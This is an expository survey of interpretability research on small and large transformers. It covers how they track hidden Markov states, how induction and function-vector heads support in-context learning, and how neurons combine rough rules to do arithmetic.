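Nguyen trained a one-layer transformer on multiplication modulo 113 and arranged the numbers from 1 to 112 by their exponents. The embeddings then had only four important frequencies. Of the 512 neurons, 496 had more than 85 per cent of their variation at a single frequency, compared with none when the numbers were in their usual order. Nguyen found the same mechanism in about 80 per cent of networks with different random starting weights.

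This is strong evidence that the network adds exponents, because we would have no reason to expect such regularity in that order otherwise. It is weaker evidence that the network uses a Clock to add them, because circular embeddings and single-frequency neurons also occur in networks that average, and Nguyen's network has learnable attention, which allows either method. A better test would be to group its neurons by frequency and check whether the pairs form a ring or a disc.

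## How transformers track a hidden state

Knowing that a network adds modulo 113 does little to predict whether it does so by multiplying or by averaging. Researchers have had more success with networks that predict the next token in a sequence produced by a hidden process. Probability theory specifies what an optimal predictor of such a sequence must track, and the design of attention limits how a transformer can track it. Together, these constraints account for most of what researchers found inside a small trained transformer.

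### A process with three hidden states

A hidden Markov model generates tokens from a state that the predictor cannot observe. At each step the state changes at random, with probabilities that depend only on its previous value, and emits a token. The usual example in this research, Mess3, has three states, A, B and C, and three tokens, a, b and c. At each step the state moves to each of the other two states with probability $x$ and otherwise stays the same. It then emits the matching token (a for A, and so on) with probability $\alpha$ and each of the other two tokens with probability $(1-\alpha)/2$.

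Let $x$ be 0.15 and $\alpha$ be 0.6. The state then stays the same 70 per cent of the time and emits its own token 60 per cent of the time, so an a makes state A likely but not certain. The best a predictor can do is keep a probability for each state, called a belief state, and revise it after every token with Bayes' rule:

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(z)}}{\eta\, T^{(z)}\mathbf{1}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the row of three probabilities before the token $z$, and $\eta'$ is the row after it. Entry $(i, j)$ of the matrix $T^{(z)}$ is the probability that state $i$ changes to state $j$ and emits $z$. The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator is the probability of seeing $z$.

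Suppose the first two tokens are a and b.

| Stage | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any token | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After a | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After the state has had a chance to change | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Multiplied by each state's probability of emitting b | 0.096 | 0.156 | 0.052 |
| After b (divided by the total, 0.304) | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

The 0.48 in the third row is 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.20, because the state could have stayed at A or moved there from B or C. Each update starts from the result of the previous one, so the procedure is recursive.

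### What the best predictor has to know

Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted triangle inside it. Plotting the belief state for every possible sequence of tokens therefore produces a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller versions of itself. Researchers call the arrangement of these points the belief-state geometry.

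Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, argued that training should produce this geometry inside a network. The average loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the true ones. Two histories can give the same probabilities for the next token but different ones for later tokens, so a predictor that treats them as identical will eventually do worse. The argument is strict for a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and carries only its internal state forward, but weaker for a transformer, which can look back at earlier tokens.

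Researchers trained a transformer on Mess3 and used linear regression to predict the exact belief state from the 64 numbers in its residual stream. The predicted points formed the expected fractal. The regression worked about as well when they fitted it on 20 per cent of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, all the predicted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression had not imposed the shape on the data.

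In Mess3, the next-token probabilities determine the belief state, so a network that represented only those probabilities would produce the same fractal. In a second process, the two kinds of representation would differ. This process emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1, and repeats. An optimal predictor needs 36 belief states, several of which give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's representations closely followed the distances between belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect fit) but not the distances between next-token probabilities ($R^2 = 0.31$). The researchers had to combine activity from all the layers to find this geometry, because no single layer contained it.

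Optimal prediction constrains what information a network has, but not how the network represents it. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the second task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. They did not test whether their trained networks used the belief states, or examine how the networks computed them.

### What attention can add up

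The exact update requires the belief state from the previous step, which attention in a one-layer transformer cannot read. Each earlier position holds only its own token, because no previous layer has combined it with the tokens before it. Attention can only weight a contribution from each token and add up the results.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out a version of belief updating that fits this limit. It starts from the probabilities before any token and adds one correction per token, calculated as if that token were the only one the predictor had seen:

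$$r = \pi + \sum_{n=0}^{d-1}\left(b_{n}\,T^{n} - \pi\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the baseline (one third for each state), $d$ is the number of tokens so far, and $b_n$ is the belief state based only on the token $n$ steps back. Multiplying by $T^n$, where $T$ contains the probabilities of moving between states, accounts for possible changes of state since that token.

For the sequence a, b, the token a by itself gives 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. One further step changes these values to 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26, and subtracting the baseline gives the correction for a.

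| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Correction for a, one step back | +0.147 | −0.073 | −0.073 |
| Correction for b, the current token | −0.133 | +0.267 | −0.133 |
| Constrained update | 0.347 | 0.527 | 0.127 |
| Exact update | 0.316 | 0.513 | 0.171 |

The two results are close after two tokens but can diverge over longer sequences. During a long run of a's, the exact probability of state A levels off at 0.82, while the sum reaches 0.93, because each a adds as much as it would if the others had not already made A likely. If the tokens are more informative, the sum can give a state a negative probability. Something after attention therefore has to correct the sum.

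The formula also shows how quickly old tokens should lose influence. If a state has probability $p$, then one step later it has probability

$$p' = (1-2x)\,p + x\,(1-p) = x + (1-3x)\,p$$

Subtracting one third from both sides gives $p' - \tfrac13 = (1-3x)(p - \tfrac13)$. Each step therefore multiplies a token's correction by $1-3x$, so the correction from a token $n$ steps back is $(1-3x)^n$ times its original size. At $x = 0.15$ the factor is 0.55, and the successive weights are 1, 0.55, 0.30, 0.17 and 0.09.

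### What the trained networks contained

Piotrowski and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on Mess3 with different values of $x$ and $\alpha$ and recorded their activity on every sequence of up to ten tokens. If attention computes the constrained update, the weight a head gives to a token should shrink by a factor of $1-3x$ for each step further back in the sequence, whatever the tokens are. The weights closely followed this pattern in the network with $x = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.6$.

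The theory also correctly predicts the directions of the value vectors, which are what a head would add to the residual stream from each position before weighting. They point towards the corners of a triangle, one for each of the three tokens. A token's influence depends on its attention weight multiplied by the length of its value vector, so a position that receives unusually high attention should have a shorter vector. The first position received much more attention than the others, and its value vector was correspondingly short.

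The theory's prediction of how much each token's embedding contributes to the sum was wrong in one detail. For the first two positions, the embeddings lay along the predicted line but pointed the opposite way. Piotrowski and colleagues do not know why.

The residual stream contained two different fractals. After attention but before the MLP, the points matched the constrained update. This match was close only for values of $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.6, and it gradually got worse outside that range. When a new token arrives, the constrained update shrinks the old sum towards the centre of the triangle by a factor of 0.55 and shifts it in the new token's direction, so the whole pattern consists of three shrunken copies of itself. After the MLP, the points matched the exact belief states. The MLP evidently stretches some regions and compresses others to turn the first pattern into the second,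 but the researchers have not worked out how its neurons do this.

Piotrowski and colleagues noticed the decay of attention in their networks and then derived the full theory from the idea it suggested, so the decay is not quite a prediction made in advance. A more demanding test is the case where $x$ is greater than one third, which makes the factor $1-3x$ negative. At $x = 0.5$, for example, the state always changes, so evidence that it was A one step ago is evidence against A now. The weights should be 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 and so on, but attention weights cannot be negative.

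A single head therefore cannot produce the required sum, but two heads can if their value vectors point in opposite directions and one head attends to tokens an even number of steps back while the other attends to tokens an odd number of steps back. As expected, networks with one head predicted less well at these settings and represented the belief states incompletely. Networks with two heads developed opposite value vectors and matched the theory.

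### Why both constraints were necessary

Knowing only that the network predicts optimally would not have shown how it reaches its belief states. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) reports that transformers and three kinds of recurrent network trained on Mess3 all had essentially the same final fractal geometry, while networks with random weights did not have it. Recurrent networks process tokens one at a time and transformers process them in parallel, so the fractal is about equally likely under either method and cannot show which one a network uses.

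The limits of attention alone would have allowed even more possibilities. A head could weight all earlier tokens equally or attend only to the latest one. Both patterns are easy to build but predict badly. At $x = 0.15$, a token five steps back should have only 5 per cent of its original effect, so equal weights give it too much influence. A head that attends only to the latest token loses the useful evidence in the previous few.

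A one-layer transformer's design therefore rules out exact recursive updating in the attention step, and the task makes poor sums unlikely. This leaves roughly the best sum that attention can compute, followed by a correction. This conclusion also assumes that training finds a good solution among those the design allows, which is why the measurements of attention and value vectors matter.

In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) report a result that seems at first to contradict this account. They trained a similar network, a one-layer transformer with a single head, on a different process with three hidden states, and concluded that it predicts from a short window of recent tokens. Its output weights were close to those of the best linear predictor that uses the last eight tokens, and extending the window beyond about six tokens made little difference.

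But a linear predictor of this kind adds up contributions that each depend only on a token and its distance. The constrained update does the same, with contributions that decay smoothly. In Mess3 with $x = 0.15$, a token six steps back has less than 3 per cent of its original weight, so a window that stopped there would look almost the same. The two accounts therefore largely agree about attention. They differ more on whether the sum needs correcting. Dai and colleagues tested the activity after attention mainly by how often its best guess was right. This test could easily miss the correction, because the exact and constrained updates often have the same best guess, as they do for the sequence a, b.

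### Other networks and richer processes

Riechers and colleagues also used processes that no hidden Markov model with a finite number of states can generate. One of them has a compact description that uses the mathematics of quantum physics, in which the belief states fill part of a disc instead of a triangle. Transformers and recurrent networks, all of them ordinary software, learned the disc and fitted it much better than the beliefs of an approximate model with finitely many states. The result suggests that the constraint from above does not depend on the data having a few distinct hidden states.

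The choice of network matters more when the process changes from one sequence to the next. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) generated a new hidden Markov model for each sequence and described it at the start of the sequence. They compared each network's uncertainty with that of the exact belief state. Among networks of similar size, the average error was 0.049 bits for a transformer and 0.024 for Mamba, a recurrent design whose updates depend on the input. It was 0.41 for an LSTM, an older recurrent design, and 0.40 for an MLP without attention.

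The LSTM's failure is consistent with its success on Mess3, because a network trained on one process can store the transition probabilities in its weights, while here the LSTM had to read new probabilities and apply them at every step. It might have learned to do so with different training.

Agarwal and colleagues go further and infer that the transformer learned a recursive algorithm. In a transformer built for this task, the error was tiny on sequences of 20 steps, the length used in training, and grew smoothly to 0.029 bits on sequences of 50 steps. This is evidence against a method specific to the first 20 positions, but weaker evidence for recursion, because a sum whose weights depend only on distance would also show no sudden change in error at step 20. A transformer with several layers can carry out some steps in sequence, but the number of layers limits how many.

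When a process has several independent parts, optimal prediction doesn't determine how a network should store its beliefs. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined the outputs of five small processes into single tokens, without marking which part of a token came from which process. A belief about each process varies in two dimensions. Five separate beliefs therefore need $5 \times 2 = 10$ dimensions, while a joint belief about all the combinations would need $3^5 - 1 = 242$. Both allow optimal prediction if the processes are independent.

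The transformers used about ten dimensions, in five perpendicular subspaces, even when they had room to represent a joint belief about all the processes. When the researchers linked the processes so that keeping a separate belief about each process lost some information, the networks still learned the separate beliefs first and added dimensions later. A partly trained network can therefore depart systematically from optimal prediction, and researchers who looked only for the optimal belief state would misread it.

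### From synthetic sequences to text

All these experiments used synthetic data from a process the researchers chose, so they could calculate the exact belief state after every token. Nobody can do this for ordinary text, whose hidden states are unknown. Shai and colleagues noted in 2024 that a full belief state for natural language would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a language model would have to compress it.

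Dai and colleagues gave 12 pretrained language models synthetic sequences in their prompts, from which the models had to infer both the process and the state. The models' predictions usually approached the optimal ones as the sequences got longer. In Qwen-3-1.7B, which has 28 layers, a linear readout could recover the exact belief state almost perfectly from the second layer onwards.

They then used activation patching to test whether the model relied on this information. For a process with a slowly changing state and noisy tokens, the belief state was already readable in the first three layers at the final position, but replacing the activity there did not move the prediction as expected. Replacing it in later layers did. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, the belief state was readable but patching failed altogether. These results are a good reason to be cautious about the earlier studies that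 relied on regression alone.

Dai and colleagues found that, of the methods they compared, predictions from a short window of recent tokens had the strongest causal effect. They concluded that the models approximate the optimal predictor instead of carrying out its recursive updates, even when a longer history would lower the loss. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) similarly describes language models as updating their beliefs roughly by Bayes' rule but giving less weight to older evidence.

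*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to real language. While one language model wrote ordinary prose, Jerpelea nudged its internal activity in one of eight unrelated directions. The direction was the hidden state. At each token, it stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea could still compute the exact belief state for comparison, because the writing model's probabilities could be calculated under each direction.

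A small transformer trained only on the resulting text tracked the hidden state. A linear readout of its activity identified the right direction 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the optimal predictor and 12.5 per cent for random guessing. The readout explained 49 per cent of the variance in the exact belief states, compared with 41 per cent for a second transformer trained on text in which the state could jump to any of the other seven. Most of the match therefore came from recognising the eight directions, and much less came from learning the ring.

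Separate evidence suggested that the first transformer had learned the ring. Jerpelea averaged its activity for each state, using only text from before the first change so that traces of a neighbouring state could not create a false ring. Of the 2,520 possible circular orders of the eight states, the true one fitted these averages best. In the second transformer, the true order fitted no better than a typical one.

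The evidence is much weaker without a planted variable. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched the language model Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose combined activity filled a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. Such a shape can arise even if each feature responds to a different kind of context and the model represents no belief about a hidden state. Levinson therefore tested whether a point's position in the shape predicted the next token better than the best single feature did. Five of 13 groups passed on at least one set of samples, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

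Only one of the five also scored well (0.42) when Levinson pushed the model's activity towards a chosen corner, though one random group reached 0.36. Its corners seem to correspond to writing in the third, first and second person. Its advantage over single features appeared only near the corners, not in the interior, where a mixture of beliefs should matter most. A second language model, asked which corner a passage came from, rarely recognised the second-person corner.

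## How language models learn from examples in the prompt

Ordinary text repeats itself, and this regularity is easy to measure even though nobody can list the hidden states behind the text. A surname that follows a first name once in a story will probably follow it again. A language model can use such a pattern even if the name never occurred in its training data. It can also learn a task from a few examples. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", it continues with "Cairo". Researchers call both abilities in-context learning, because the model uses information in the prompt without any change to its weights.

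The best-known mechanism for learning from examples in the prompt is the induction head, an attention head that copies whatever followed the current token earlier in the text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) suggested in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that these heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. Later experiments confirmed that induction heads copy repeated text, but found that other heads matter more when a model learns a task from examples.

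### How two heads copy a pattern

An induction head completes the pattern A B … A with B, whatever A and B are. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) uses the sequence b a e b c a b e b d e a as an example. The induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer, which attends from each position to the one before it and marks each position with the preceding token.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
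|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | b | a | e | b | c | a | b | e | b | d | e | a |
| Mark (previous token) | – | b | a | e | b | c | a | b | e | b | d | e |

The induction head then compares the last token, a, with the marks. The token matches the marks at positions 3 and 7. In the exact version of the task, only the latest match counts, so the head attends to position 7, where the token is b, and raises the logit for b. A trained head might divide its attention between the two matches and raise the logits for both e and b.

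This arrangement is hard to trace in the weights of a large model, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on a sequence of random tokens that occurs twice. During the second copy, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one in the first copy, and raises that token's logit. Because the tokens are random, the model cannot be relying on a memorised phrase.

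### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer transformer, such as those trained on Mess3, each earlier position holds only its own token, so position 7 would have no mark for the last a to match. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that a one-layer transformer needs a size that grows with the length of the text to work around this.

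Their proof uses a puzzle about two people. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, and Bob has a number between 1 and $k$. Alice sends Bob one message, and he must then name the bit at that position in her string. She doesn't know which bit he needs, so her message must be at least $k$ bits long. With a shorter one, she would have to send the same message for two different strings.

A one-layer transformer that always copied correctly would give them a way to solve the puzzle. Suppose Alice has 1011 and Bob has the number 2. They combine their information into one sequence, with Alice's bits in bold:

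0 **1** ? **0** 0 **1** 0 **1** ?

Bob puts a question mark before the one of Alice's bits that he needs and a 0 before each of the others. The sequence ends with another question mark. An induction head would complete it with the token that followed the first question mark, which is Alice's second bit, 0.

To get this answer, Bob needs the output of each attention head at the last position. This is a weighted average of information from all positions:

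$$Y = \frac{\sum_{\text{Alice}} w_j v_j + \sum_{\text{Bob}} w_j v_j}{\sum_{\text{Alice}} w_j + \sum_{\text{Bob}} w_j}$$

Here $v_j$ is the information from position $j$, and $w_j$ is its weight before the weights are scaled to add up to 1. In a single layer, both depend only on the token at position $j$, on $j$ itself and on the final question mark, so Alice can calculate her two sums without knowing Bob's number. If the network has $h$ heads, $m$ numbers per position and $p$ bits of precision, she can send the sums for every head in a constant multiple of $hmp$ bits. The message must contain at least $k$ bits and the sequence has $n = 2k+1$ tokens, so $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to $n$.

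The argument fails for two layers, because after the first layer the information at Alice's positions can depend on Bob's tokens. Two layers can solve the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed width, and precision that grows only logarithmically with $n$.

The theorem constrains real networks less than it may seem to. A layer with 8 heads, 768 numbers per position and 16 bits of precision has an $hmp$ of about 98,000. The theorem doesn't exclude a one-layer network of this ordinary size that copies perfectly across several thousand tokens, or a smaller one that is right on most inputs but not all. For small models, training results are better evidence. Olsson and colleagues report that induction heads appeared in two-layer models but not in one-layer models, and Sanford and colleagues cite an experiment in which one-layer models were hard to train on the task.

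The theorem also does not determine which mechanism a deeper network will learn. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with 1.7 billion parameters and a built-in part for copying. These models copied random sequences better than ordinary models did, but had only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models. The number of induction heads a model develops therefore depends on what else in the model can copy.

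### Data that reward using the prompt

A network that can use its prompt may still memorise answers instead. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) investigated which training data lead to which strategy. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence contained eight labelled pictures of characters, followed by a ninth for the network to label. Every character kept the same label throughout training.

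In some sequences, which they called bursty, the ninth character had already appeared three times. The network could find its label in the sequence or remember it from earlier training, so a correct answer didn't reveal which it had done. The researchers therefore used two tests in which only one strategy works:

- **Using the prompt.** The sequence contains two characters that the network has never seen, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random. Guessing succeeds half the time.
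- **Using memory.** The ninth character is familiar from training but does not appear among the first eight. Guessing succeeds about once in 1,600 attempts.

With more bursty sequences, networks did better on the first test and worse on the second. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, as did greater variation in the handwriting. Giving each character several possible labels also made networks use the prompt more.

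In these experiments all characters were equally common, and no network did well on both tests. Some networks did well on both when a few characters were common and most were rare, which is roughly how words are distributed in natural language. These networks memorised the common characters and used the prompt for unfamiliar ones. Recurrent networks of similar size did not learn to use the prompt from the same data, so the data alone do not determine the strategy.

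Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, connected the data to a specific component. They trained two-layer models on artificial text based on the word pairs in web pages. They varied how often an earlier token returned ($P_A$) and how often the same token followed it again ($P_B$). Induction heads formed above a boundary of roughly

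$$P_B = 0.156\,P_A^{-0.378}$$

The same continuation has to follow about 37 per cent of the time if returning tokens make up 10 per cent of the text, and about 89 per cent of the time if they make up 1 per cent. In natural text, the researchers could also predict when induction heads would form from just the length of each training text and the number of texts per update. The correlation between predicted and observed times was 0.986, and the number of parameters made no significant difference. We can therefore learn quite specific things about a part from evidence at higher levels, at least when the part does something as simple as copying.

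### Loss against complexity

Chan and colleagues noticed that some networks first learned to use the prompt and later switched to memory. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this as a trade-off in which memorising gives a lower loss on the training data but is more complex.

In one of three settings, a small transformer is given the colours of balls drawn from an urn and predicts the colour of the next one. The training data come from a fixed set of urns. A memorising predictor calculates which of these urns the balls probably came from. A generalising predictor is not limited to these urns and estimates the mixture of colours, which could be any mixture, from the balls drawn so far.

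Suppose there are two training urns, one with 20 per cent red balls and one with 80 per cent. After ten red balls in a row, the memorising predictor assigns almost all the probability to the second urn, so it predicts red for the next ball with probability 0.80. A generalising predictor that starts with all mixtures equally likely predicts red with probability 11/12, or about 0.92. The memorising predictor is more accurate than the generalising one on the training urns but less accurate on new urns.

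Wurgaft and colleagues predict the network's output as a mixture of the two. The weight on the memorising predictor is $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$, where

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \log 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\big)$$

Here $N$ is the amount of training and $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training data. $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data each one needs. They fit $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the networks' outputs.

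Early in training $N$ is small, so the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. Later the first term can exceed it, and the network switches to memorising. With more urns there is more to memorise, so the switch comes later. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the difference in complexity would delay the switch by a factor of four, other things being equal.

The formula fitted the networks' outputs closely, including in conditions the researchers had not used to set the three numbers. On average it explained 97 per cent of the variance in a linear regression task and matched the network's output 92 per cent of the time in a classification task. In the urn task, the rank correlation was 0.97.

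This is strong evidence about which strategy a network follows, but much weaker evidence about its parts, because the method never uses the weights. A network could produce the same mixture by adding the outputs of separate circuits for memorising and generalising, or by using one circuit that changes gradually during training. The formula also covers only two strategies. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that the size of a compressed program may be a poor guide to how hard the program is for a transformer to implement.

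### Which heads matter for learning a task

Olsson and colleagues based their proposal on 34 transformers. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Early in training this measure improved suddenly, just as induction heads formed. In small models, ablating those heads removed much of the improvement. For large models, they acknowledged that their evidence was mainly correlational.

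Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested the idea on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry information about the task the examples demonstrate. To identify function-vector heads, researchers shuffle the answers in a prompt, so that Greece might be paired with Beijing. They then replace one head's output with its average on correct prompts for the same task. If the right answer becomes more likely, the head probably carries information about the task.

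Induction heads and function-vector heads overlap little. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2 per cent for both, and in the others the overlap was between 5 and 15 per cent. But function-vector heads usually scored higher on the induction test than 90 to 95 per cent of all heads, so ablating many induction heads tends to disable some function-vector heads too. Yin and Steinhardt therefore protected the top 2 per cent of one kind while they ablated the other. They replaced between 1 and 20 per cent of a model's heads with their average outputs and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt.

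| Heads ablated | Accuracy on tasks learned from examples | Improvement in loss from token 50 to token 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Little affected; similar to ablating random heads in models above 1 billion parameters | Reduced more, in models above 345 million parameters |
| Function-vector heads | Much lower, especially in larger models | Reduced less |

The difference in the last column shrank as models got larger, while the difference in accuracy grew.

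These results suggest why researchers gave induction heads too much credit. They had studied these heads mostly in small models, and in the smallest model tested here the two kinds of head were about equally important for learning tasks. Earlier ablations had also disabled heads that did both jobs. Yin and Steinhardt think the choice of measure mattered most. A model's loss can fall over the course of a text because names and phrases recur, even if the model is no better at learning a task from examples.

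Induction heads remain important for copying itself. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on synthetic repeated sequences when researchers ablated all their induction heads. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect. But other components contribute even to copying. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), ablating the strongest induction head of a 70-million-parameter model changed a copying score by 1.41, while ablating the MLP in the same layer changed it by 2.16.

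### Whether induction heads are a stepping stone

Induction heads might be necessary during training, even if the finished model hardly uses them to learn tasks from the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, but no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjectured that induction heads help a model develop the more complex mechanism of function-vector heads.

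Ablating heads in a finished model cannot test this, so Şahin, Feucht and colleagues changed the training (*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, 2025). They trained a 1-billion-parameter model but ignored its errors on any token it could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier token. This removed 31.7 per cent of the tokens from the loss, which also shows how common such repetition is in ordinary text.

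| | Ordinary training | No reward for copying |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that ever scored above 80% on the induction test, out of 128 | 12 | 1 |
| Accuracy on 34 tasks that require more than copying | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Accuracy on the same tasks when the answer never appears among the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The model became much worse at copying but learned the other tasks about equally well. The last row suggests that the ordinary model owed part of its accuracy to copying answers that happened to be in the prompt. Having fewer tokens to learn from does not alone explain the loss of copying ability. After 5,000 steps, accuracy at repeating random sequences was 93.7 per cent with ordinary training, 13.3 per cent when the researchers removed the reward for copying, and 93.5 per cent when they instead ignored the same number of tokens at random.

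Function-vector heads still formed, and the model still relied on them for these tasks. This is good evidence that the sudden appearance of many strong induction heads is not a necessary stage. It doesn't fully refute the conjecture, because one strong induction head and several weaker ones remained, and they may have been enough for function-vector heads to start forming.

### Heads that work against the answer

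Function-vector heads also differ from one another. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) gave three Pythia models pairs of numbers labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, such as A if the sum is greater than 7. After four examples, the model had to label a new pair. Wang found that some of the heads that responded to the examples' labels made the correct answer more likely, while others, called cancellers, made it less likely.

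Ablating the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and type of rule. The largest gain was in the smallest model, where accuracy on one type of rule rose from 54.6 to 61.4 per cent. In that case, ablating the supporting heads lowered the correct answer's lead in log-probability by 0.25, and ablating the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Ablating both groups together barely changed the lead, so a researcher who ran only that test would have concluded that neither group mattered.

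The models were not very good at these tasks, and tasks with only two possible answers are a narrow test. But the result is a reason for caution about any ablation of a whole group of heads, including Yin and Steinhardt's, because such an ablation measures only the group's net effect. Later parts of the network may also compensate for the loss. A head's role can even change with the task. A group of heads that acted as cancellers in one of the rule tasks supported the correct answer when the model had to give antonyms.

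### What training reveals about the parts

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, propose studying language models at Marr's three levels. At the computational level they start with the training objective, because people chose it and know exactly what it is. A model trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even if how common it is doesn't matter to the task. When researchers asked GPT-4 to count the letters in a list, it was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17 per cent when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in writing.

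The training objective gave researchers a reason to expect this error, but many mechanisms could produce it. Common numbers might start with higher logits, for example, or the model might count less accurately when the total is unusual. Ku and colleagues accept that explaining how a network produces its behaviour requires intervening on its parts. They suggest using departures from the ideal solution to decide which behaviours need such an explanation.

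Ku and colleagues place induction heads at the implementation level and describe them as implementing in-context learning. That description is reasonable for copying but too broad for learning a task from examples. The description of an induction head also covers two of Marr's levels, because matching and copying is an algorithm and a pair of heads in successive layers is one way to implement it. Ku and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks blur the line between the two levels.

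Evidence from training can still reveal a good deal about the parts, as when Aoyama and colleagues predicted the formation of induction heads, but it reveals less about how much a model will rely on them. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained three models on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The first was an ordinary transformer with 36 layers and 3 billion parameters. They grew the second to the same depth from four layers by repeatedly duplicating some of them. The third used one block of eight layers twice.

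In all three models, ablating function-vector heads impaired learning from examples more than ablating induction heads did, while the reverse was true for the improvement in loss over a text, as in Yin and Steinhardt's models. But when Kapl and colleagues ablated more induction heads, both abilities declined more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. All three models had the same training data, so the data cannot explain this difference.

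The way the researchers built the grown model explains where its induction heads are. Ten of its twelve strongest induction heads descend from two heads in the original four-layer network, and copies of those two heads recur every four layers. The ordinary model has no comparable pattern.

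## How large language models add numbers, and which parts explain it

A language model with a few billion parameters usually completes "36+59=" with 95, without writing down any steps. Researchers have explained this ability with three kinds of part: single neurons, shapes formed by the model's activity, and features that a second network learned to pick out. Interventions support all three accounts, so either some of them are wrong or we can divide the same mechanism into parts in more than one way.

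### Neurons as a collection of rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. Each prompt contained two numbers and one of the four basic operations. The researchers chose numbers that the models treat as single tokens, so the models produced an answer such as 158 all at once rather than digit by digit.

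Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer. The researchers then replaced everything outside this circuit with its average activity and measured the circuit's faithfulness:

$$F = \frac{N_{\text{circuit}} - N_{\text{none}}}{N_{\text{full}} - N_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $N$ is the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit. The subscripts indicate whether only the circuit, no part, or every part of the model is working normally. $N_{\text{full}}$ is always 1 because the researchers used only prompts that the model answered correctly.

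The average faithfulness in the smaller Llama model was 0.96, but this is not the share of prompts the circuit answered correctly. If $N_{\text{none}}$ were 0.5, it would correspond to an $N_{\text{circuit}}$ of 0.98. On any single prompt, an $N_{\text{circuit}}$ below 1 means that some wrong answer has a higher logit than the right one.

About 200 neurons in each of these MLPs, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for high faithfulness, and most responded to a simple pattern. For example, one neuron responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, whatever the second is. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

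Many rough rules can together give an exact answer. Suppose one neuron favours results from 150 to 180, another favours even results, and a third favours results that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Only 158, 168 and 178 satisfy all three rules. A fourth neuron that favours results from 155 to 165 would leave only 158.

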